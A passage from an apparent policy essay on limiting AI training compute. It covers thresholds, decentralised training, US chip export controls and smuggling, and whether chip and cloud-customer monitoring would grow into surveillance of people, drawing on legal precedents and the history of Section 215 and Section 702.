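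If that pattern holds, a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the lower rows of the table suggest, because people confined to small clusters would get only part of the benefit. Epoch AI calculates that the findings imply the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.2 a year at 10^23 operations. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18, so this figure extrapolates from them by a factor of 100,000. Much of the recent progress may also have come from better training data, which could help small developers.

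MIRI's draft would also slow this progress by banning some AI research. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks that a halt probably could not last more than a few months without such rules, and that rules for human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

### Training spread over many sites

A rule about large clusters also depends on large training runs happening in large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this could change: a developer could link several clusters (distributed training), or many contributors could pool their machines over the internet (decentralised training). A company that links its own data centres is still easy to find, but a network of volunteers may have no owner whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues expect both kinds to make training harder to detect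 and shut down. They also see advantages in decentralised training, including less concentration of power, and they think export controls on chips would still be useful.

Training runs over the internet are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the largest at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what frontier models use. These runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up before 2030, mainly because volunteers and small firms could not gather enough chips. Spreading the work across many sites also wastes computing. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site for the same result.

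The lower a government sets its limit on training, the more it has to worry about scattered machines. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is well short of a limit of 10^26 but twenty times the 10^24 at which MIRI's ban would begin. The largest training runs done over the internet in 2025 were already close to 10^24.

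Current practice may also understate the problem, because companies have no reason to train anywhere but in huge, efficient data centres while large runs are legal. Scher and Thiergart expect that under a ban, a state that wanted to cheat would spread its training over many sites, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, which would extend monitoring from data centres to the network everybody uses.

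### Abilities that the training figure leaves out

Most thresholds count the operations used in training, but a model can become more capable afterwards. Its users can train it further on a specific task, connect it to tools or let it reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning needs more computing each time the model runs. Barnett notes that if a dangerous ability needed a lot of this computing, only large clusters could provide it, and a government might already be monitoring those. The attacker in case B has only eight chips, which could not provide much.

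Running a model is getting cheaper too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites 9- to 900-fold yearly drops in the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware and from smaller models trained for longer. For open-weight models on one science test, better methods alone cut the price about threefold a year. An attack that needs eight rented chips this year may need fewer next year.

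Developers can also copy abilities from a stronger model by training a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the computing. That thirtyfold reduction equals about three years of progress at the threefold rate, or eighteen months at the tenfold rate. However, this is only one example, from a time when language models were far simpler.

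Developers can copy a stronger model only if somebody has already built it. If one country limited training while others carried on, its developers could quickly get around the limit by learning from foreign models. If training halted worldwide, developers could copy only the models that already existed. The same limit could therefore be fairly effective as part of a treaty but nearly useless as a national law.

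### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, made many of these points in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called thresholds in their current form shortsighted and likely to fail. The link between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small models often overtake much larger ones within a year or so. A regulator who relies on a fixed number of operations therefore assumes knowledge of which abilities appear at which size, which nobody can predict well.

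Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. Computing is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do with each model based on the examination. Their *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes thresholds as "one tool among many" and recommends that regulators supplement them with tests of ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

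The two sides agree on more than it seems, since a computing threshold can be a useful filter without measuring danger exactly. Hooker's criticism is much more damaging to a ban, which would stop a harmless model above the threshold from being built, while a filter would only require its developer to fill in forms and run tests. Either policy would miss a dangerous model below its threshold, so a government that relied on the threshold would have a false sense of safety.

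A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators would have to examine many models that were no longer at the frontier, while better methods would let dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold. A government has to raise its threshold over time to follow only the most advanced companies, but lower it to stop a particular dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act would not allow the threshold to be lowered.

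Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in method, but nobody knows the right adjustment. Epoch AI's range for these improvements, 2 to 50 times a year, would multiply the raw figure by anything from 4 to 2,500 over two years. A company could reasonably dispute whatever number the regulator chose, so regulators will probably have to rely more on tests of what models can do.

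### The record of American export controls

The closest thing to a real limit on computing is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. It has changed direction several times, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describe.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China |
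| October 2023 | Tightened and extended the restrictions |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips |
| April 2025 | Restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then relented in July |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 |
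| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres |

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the export of model weights, but only for certain closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Even the broadest of these rules would not have applied to the model in case B.

The decision on the H200 shows how much access to computing power a government can restore at once. The January 2026 rule that carried it out, published in the Federal Register, limited a seller's shipments to China and Macau to half of what it shipped for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could still allow up to a million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. By 11 May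 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Many chips reached China anyway. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, though courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. The largest case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro.

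Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes, including purchases by universities and research institutes.

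These numbers matter for case C because a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs 29,000 chips, less than a twentieth of what smugglers have probably brought in already. A new register would start without the smuggled chips. Many different owners hold them, so a secret developer would have to gather them in one place or link them together, but a state could probably do that.

China also makes its own chips, but they are slower and it makes far fewer of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is held back by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. Its chips are also likely to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

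Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI computing power at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That can still be a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose Huawei chips equal about 81,000 H100s. At 40% use, they could do 10^26 operations in roughly five weeks, or somewhat longer if Huawei's less mature software lowers that percentage. Export controls have therefore not prevented China from training models above the usual threshold, but they have probably kept it from training as many, or as large, as American companies can.

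### The Commerce rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, because the controls covered physical shipments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to computing equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, most of it from domestic companies and from chips rented remotely.

The Commerce Department's licence rule for data centres with large Chinese customers, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers customers from other countries under an American arms embargo, counts linked data centres as one, and gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies. The rule formally repeals most of the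 AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

A customer just below the rule's limit of about 760 H100s could do 10^24 operations in 38 days but would need ten years to do 10^26 operations. The rule therefore seriously hinders frontier training but not a run the size of MIRI's limit.

Enforcement has been slow. Officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, two years before the rule. Then the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made the subject urgent. A limit on training after a deadly accident might get more attention at first, but it would depend on the same kind of inspectors and prosecutors in later years.

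### What a delay is worth

Defenders of controls can accept most of this and still reply that a limit gains time even if some people get around it. The delay may be only the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan expect for anyone who can use open models, but it is longer for a country that has to build its own hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

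The delay is longest for small groups that have to train a model from scratch. Suppose a frontier company needs 10^26 operations today to train a model with a given ability. Sixteen H100s can do about 5.5 × 10^22 in 100 days, so the requirement must fall by a factor of 1,800 before they are enough. That takes about three years if the requirement falls tenfold a year, and nearly seven if it falls threefold. But few small groups will train from scratch if they can download a model with the same ability, so the delay lasts only until somebody publishes one.

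*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to study a halt between rival countries. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, it loses its lead, but the follower takes twelve months to catch up rather than six. The follower slows down because it initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes.

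If both countries stop, each has to worry that the other will secretly start again. In Gan's model, companies keep installing chips during the pause, and the total doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and eventually the monitoring costs one of the countries more than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months.

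If both countries keep up their safety research and can verify each other's, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. Two countries with equal computing power would have less time, because a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, so they show how these factors interact rather than how long a real treaty would last. But they suggest that a halt meant to last for decades, like MIRI's, would need to limit the supply of new chips as well as their use.

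Extra time helps only if people use it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research would reduce the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, but this number is also part of the scenario and has not been measured. Researchers might learn much less if they could not study more capable models. The benefit to hospitals is easier to picture, because a year is long enough to harden a network.

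## Would watching chips become watching people?

The computing needed to build a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to stop everyone from building a dangerous one must watch ever smaller machines, and eventually the people who use them. This is the main reason to expect the fourth step, the spread of monitoring from machines to people, and it applies even if officials have no bad motives.

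### How the scope could grow

Suppose case C leads a legislature to promise that nobody will again train a model able to bring down a hospital network. At first, inspectors need to watch only data centres with thousands of chips, which belong to large companies and governments. A few years later, a few hundred chips are enough to train such a model, and many universities and ordinary businesses own that many. Once sixteen chips are enough, most people who want them will rent them, so inspectors need customers' names as well as the addresses of buildings, and rental companies have to pool their records. If home computers become powerful enough, the government must either monitor homes or restrict the research that keeps reducing the computing needed for training.

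A scheme can also cover more models over time while its threshold stays the same. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested an initial threshold at the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023, but Egan and Heim expected the number to rise as developers used more computing.

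They modelled their scheme on banking, where the same thing has happened. Since 1972, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Inflation has since cut the value of that sum by more than four-fifths, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions, and by 2023 financial firms were filing about 20 million reports a year. Some customers split their deposits to stay below the threshold, and Congress made that a crime. In March 2025 the Treasury temporarily lowered the threshold to $200 for money-transfer and similar businesses in 30 postcodes near the Mexican border, then raised it to $1,000 six months later.

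Officials may also find new uses for the records. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would collect the home addresses, birth dates and government identity numbers of a large customer's owners and key staff. The government could later use the same checks to enforce safety standards. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies' records could help measure AI's effect on the environment. These are reasonable aims, but each new use gives another agency a reason to keep the records and ask for more.

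The proposals differ on how far monitoring should extend from chips to people. Bostrom's argument allows even universal monitoring. MIRI would restrict research instead of monitoring homes, which would place much heavier limits on a small group of people. Baker and colleagues would cover only very large projects, and Buterin would exempt consumer devices.

Egan and Heim reject monitoring all AI computing because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They would rely on other safeguards against small models, even though some of those models already raise concerns about chemical weapons. But they also say the computing threshold for monitoring may have to fall as methods improve, and they set no lower limit. They would let the threshold rise if society became better at handling the risks, so hardening the hospitals could help reduce surveillance.

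### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a government screens 10 million people who rent computing power, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software detects 99% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It will flag about ten attackers and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged customers is planning an attack.

Now suppose inspectors check 1,000 large computing sites, five of which are breaking the rules. Their test also catches 99% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, ten times the rate in the customer screening. They will flag about 5 guilty sites and 10 innocent ones, so about one in three flagged sites is guilty.

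The results differ because offenders are much rarer among the customers. A flagged customer would be as likely to be guilty as a flagged site only if the software made no more than two false alarms per million people. The classifiers that Ansari cites have a 5% error rate, and they only try to recognise AI training. At that rate, the software would raise 500,000 false alarms among 10 million customers.

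If a second check wrongly flagged 1% of the 10,000 innocent people, only 100 would remain under suspicion. But a second check helps only if it uses new information. Officials who already have customers' names and bills would have to look at what the customers run, whom they contact or how they spend their money. False alarms therefore create pressure to look more closely at innocent people.

Case B would require screening on this scale. Eight chips at $2.50 an hour each cost $20 an hour, so a system meant to catch the attacker would have to cover purchases that small. The attacker might still evade it with a stolen account.

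### What American law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives people little protection for the records businesses keep about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank's records. By the same reasoning, the government could probably get the names and bills of cloud customers without a warrant. Congress passed a law two years later giving bank customers some protection, and it could do the same for people who rent computing.

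Records that reveal more about a person have stronger legal protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because they show so much about the owner's life. A detailed log of someone's conversations with an AI model might get the same protection, while a monthly total of chip-hours probably would not. Investigators generally need a warrant for the files that customers store.

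The cloud company has rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral official first. A cloud company could make the same argument. It would probably lose if judges treated computing as a closely regulated industry, like gun dealing, in which officials may inspect without a warrant. After a deadly accident, Congress might well try to classify computing that way.

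Limits on publishing raise the question of whether code is speech. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government because export rules required a licence to publish an encryption program. The trial judge in *Bernstein v. United States* held that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that people needed permission before they could speak. The panel's ruling did not become binding precedent, because the full appeals court decided to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

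These cases give the developer of an open-weight model a reasonable but uncertain argument. Judges might treat a model's weights more like a machine than a text, because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. The government would find a limit on training easier to defend, since it restricts the use of equipment. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some research would be the hardest to defend. In 1979 a judge did temporarily stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

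Shutdown orders raise a question of due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court held that inspectors could halt a dangerous mine immediately because its owner could get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies obey first and appeal later, would probably be upheld for the same reason. Its protection for individual customers is weaker. If the government tells a cloud company to suspend an account, the company has little reason to go to court for a customer who pays $20 an hour, so the customer would need a separate right to object.

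### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. Any restriction on lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with a model version of the law, argues in *Communications and Technology* that this moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

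The act would do little to stop the measures that advocates of compute governance want. It binds only state and local government, while the federal government controls exports and would sign any treaty. It also protects computer use from limits more clearly than from monitoring, so a state could probably still require owners to register their chips. Preventing 300 deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, and the dispute would be about whether the restriction was narrow enough. After case B, a state would struggle to defend a ban on large clusters, because the attacker didn't use one. Montana's legislators dropped a requirement that operators be able to shut down AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure, and asked for a risk management policy instead.

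No other state appears to have passed such a law by August 2026. New Hampshire's bill went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), and Gizmodo reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee. Ohio's *House Bill 392* got through committee but had not passed the House. Critics worry more about local democracy than about dangerous models. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia, and objects that most of the bills would set a very high legal standard for anything a local government does. Montana's act gives some protection to residents who oppose a new data centre, because it counts preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest.

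### The Clipper chip

Opponents of controls inside chips often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the NSA designed and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. With legal authorisation, investigators could combine the halves and listen to the owner's calls.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that people could use the Clipper chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. Only 65,536 such codes exist, so a computer could try random fake blocks until one passed, usually within an hour. Sales were already poor, because buying the chip was voluntary and few people wanted a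 telephone to which the government held the key. The plan had failed by 1996.

A compulsory scheme, also from 1994, fared better. Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap, and regulators extended the duty to broadband and internet telephony in 2005. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Critics had feared that the Clipper chip would widen in scope and give spies access, and both happened under this law, which got much less attention.

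In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cited the Clipper chip to argue against any built-in way to disable the company's products. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. Nvidia argues that hackers would eventually find the switch, and points out that its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, since a hacker could use it to cause the kind of hospital failure it was supposed to prevent. The objection is much weaker against a check on a chip's location.

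The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act* that location checks need only a software update, cannot read a customer's data and cannot stop a chip from working. Under the 2025 draft of the act, companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The fund also claims that the draft explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring one. A press report relayed in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill leaves room for remote kill switches later, which is closer to that clause.

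Nvidia's software shows how monitoring can spread without a law. In December 2025, Nvidia announced the location-tracking program now called Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The program could read information from the chips but not change how they worked, and Nvidia has not added a kill switch since. Nvidia also planned to publish the code of the part that customers install so that outsiders could inspect it. Less than a year later, it was announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the program.

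### Licences for researchers

MIRI suggests in its draft that governments might keep track of where AI researchers work. The closest American precedent followed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people. Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories studying any of a list of dangerous germs and toxins to register, account for their stocks and admit inspectors. Everyone who worked with the germs or toxins needed an FBI background check. Some groups were barred from the work, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

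In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the laws had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They compared it with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. After 2002 more scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, but each million dollars of American funding produced only a fifth to a half as many papers as before. Authors also entered and left the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research.

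The laws probably don't explain the whole loss, because the government was also spending heavily on the field, and some of that money paid for new buildings. Still, licensing AI researchers could make safety research considerably more expensive, though the halt is meant to give that research time.

Background checks also can't rule out misuse by people who pass them. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, although a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the culprit was the kind of person a licensing system would give access to.

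The precedent is more reassuring about scope, because the rules never spread to ordinary microbiology. Officials have removed germs from the list as well as adding them, and in 2012 they concentrated the strictest rules on the most dangerous ones. However, the same sixteen chips can train a more capable model every year as research methods improve, whereas better methods don't turn a harmless laboratory germ into anthrax. A vial is also easier to guard than an idea that somebody can test on a rented computer.

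### What civil-liberties groups have said

Civil-liberties groups appear to have said little about tracking chips or checking cloud companies' customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped Bernstein in the encryption case, gave evidence on AI to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Its analyst, Guariglia (2026), argued that companies should not need government permission to release a model and that officials should instead make their own computer systems more secure. The statement did not cover chip tracking or customer checks.

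The group is more worried about governments using AI to watch people. Guariglia points out that privacy used to depend partly on surveillance being expensive, because following one person took a lot of work. AI can do much of that work by combining scattered records into a detailed picture of somebody's life. This makes the example of the 10 million customers more troubling. Investigating 10,000 innocent people by hand would be so expensive that an agency might abandon the screening, but software could compile a file on each of them cheaply.

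Guariglia wants Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed such a bill by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but it did not become law. A similar rule for computing would stop officials from buying customer records from a data broker when they could not get a warrant for them.

### Whether private checks can hold the line

Supporters of compute governance reply that monitors can learn what they need without seeing anybody's data. Heim and colleagues think that the billing and usage data that cloud companies already hold are probably enough to monitor large training runs.

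Sometimes the less intrusive method also works better. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University describes a comparison of five ways to find smuggled chips. Only physical inspections and signal timing met his team's standards for accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

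The reply is persuasive for large training runs and smuggled chips, but much less so for other questions. Heim and colleagues concede that a cloud company cannot yet verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope further research will let customers prove such facts while keeping the rest secret. Case B would be harder still, because eight chips running a model that attacks a hospital look much like eight chips running the same model for a small business. To tell them apart, somebody would have to examine the instructions or the network traffic.

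Private checks also limit only what a monitor learns about each person, not how many people it monitors. If every laptop had to report its location, the government would have a register of laptops even if it never saw a file. Keeping the number of people small requires a legal limit. The FRONTIER Act happens to contain one, because officials could not lower its threshold. That rule makes the Act weaker against dangerous small models, but it would protect private users. Congress could still lower the threshold after another accident.

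## Would emergency powers be given back?

Legal limits on monitoring can change after every accident, and a legislature that widens a power in a panic may never narrow it. The United States gave its security services new powers after the terrorist attacks of 2001, and France did the same after attacks in 2015. Some of these powers became permanent, while others ended after a leak, a failed vote or years of poor results.

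### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to a summary of his argument on Econlib, a free-market economics site, the government lost much of its added power after each crisis, but its power never fell back to the earlier level. Higgs was concerned with the government's power to coerce people, which is hard to judge from budgets, so a small office with a broad right of inspection could matter more to him than a large one that pays pensions.

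*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) describes what remains after an emergency ends. Some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, and court rulings from the crisis become precedents for normal times. Above all, people come to expect more from the government. Officials and private interests who already wanted the powers encourage these changes at every stage. One law that stayed in force was the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed during the First World War and President Roosevelt used in peacetime in 1933 to close every bank in the country.

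Higgs does not think every crisis leaves the government with lasting powers. According to the F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University, he holds that the ideas prevailing at the time can either check the government or encourage it. This makes his theory more believable but harder to test, because whenever a crisis leaves no lasting powers, a supporter can say that public opinion was hostile to them.

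### Posner and Vermeule's reply

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the ratchet exists. They object that the theory doesn't explain why emergency powers would rise but not fall, and that it assumes people agree to these powers without foreseeing that they might last. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore opposing trends, such as the growth of individual rights. Some severe powers have ended. Americans regained the right to challenge their detention in court after the Civil War, and the government eventually released the Japanese Americans it had interned, then apologised and paid compensation.

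A year later, in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) made a different argument, crediting emergencies with the end of slavery, social security and votes for women. All of these lasted, so Posner and Vermeule accept that crises can change government permanently and deny only that the change is usually bad. That is reasonable, since few people would want a law on hospital security to expire if 300 deaths had led to it. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

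At least one American law does include a way to end emergency powers. In the 1970s a Senate committee found 470 legal provisions that gave the president emergency powers, and four obsolete emergencies still in force, according to the history site Bunk. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let it end a president's emergency declaration by a majority vote in both houses. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes invalid unless the president could veto them. As Weitzman (2021) explains, majorities in both houses can therefore no longer end an emergency against the president's wishes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both attempts.

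### Telephone records after 11 September

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the two exceptions was Section 215, which let the FBI obtain a court order for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

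The government used Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk, a use its wording barely suggested. The NSA had been collecting these records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone, and from 2006 the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance accepted that Section 215 permitted this. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public found out about the collection in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

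In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme's records "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the board's five members endorsed the report's conclusions and two disagreed. Defenders of the programme argued that the records could quickly show that a foreign plot had no American contacts, a benefit that is hard to count.

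The majority recommended ending the programme, but Common Dreams (2015) reported that the government still had not done so a year later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and the section was due to expire on 1 June. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which PCLOB said "effectively ended" the bulk programme. The programme stopped that November after running for fourteen years, almost twelve of them in secret.

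Expiry dates did little good while the programme was secret, because Congress kept renewing a section whose real use most citizens could not know. The leak helped end the programme by giving opponents an argument and letting them bring a lawsuit, but it also took an approaching expiry date to force Congress to vote. This history is hard to reconcile with Posner and Vermeule's idea of a rational public, since people cannot weigh the long-term harm of a power they have never heard of.

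### A power the NSA gave up

Under the USA Freedom Act, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask for those of a suspect's number and of the numbers in contact with it. According to official figures that PCLOB cites, this narrower programme still collected 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. These totals include duplicates and businesses' marketing numbers. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million telephone numbers, although the government had only 11 targets that year.

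The programme cost more than $100 million over three years, and errors in the data kept recurring even after the NSA had worked to correct them. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) says that the NSA wrote 15 reports using the records, and that only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of these, the FBI vetted someone and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

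The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 and dismantled the equipment that gathered the records, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*. This is a clear case of a government fully withdrawing a surveillance power. Section 215 itself expired in March 2020 after Congress and President Trump failed to agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

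Some proposals for compute monitoring would leave billing records with the cloud companies and let officials ask only about particular customers. The episode suggests that this popular safeguard may not keep surveillance narrow, since the telephone companies also kept their own records and officials still reached millions of people through eleven targets.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, another surveillance power, has been much more durable. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name. Congress passed the section in 2008, partly to give a legal basis to secret surveillance begun after the 2001 attacks, and renewed it in 2012, 2018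 and 2024.

In April 2026 Republican leaders in the House failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the section to the end of the month (Michigan Public, 2026). A second extension lasted until 12 June. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that there were signs of progress towards a three-year deal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the section while Pulte was Trump's pick, and it lapsed for the first time.

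Collection continued after the section expired because the surveillance court approves the programme a year at a time and the law lets each approval run its full term. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of the current approval, nine months after the lapse. Until then, a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

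Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which is also supposed to carry the Chip Security Act. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" next year. The agencies have much more to lose than they did with telephone records because, according to the government, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702.

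### France's two-year emergency

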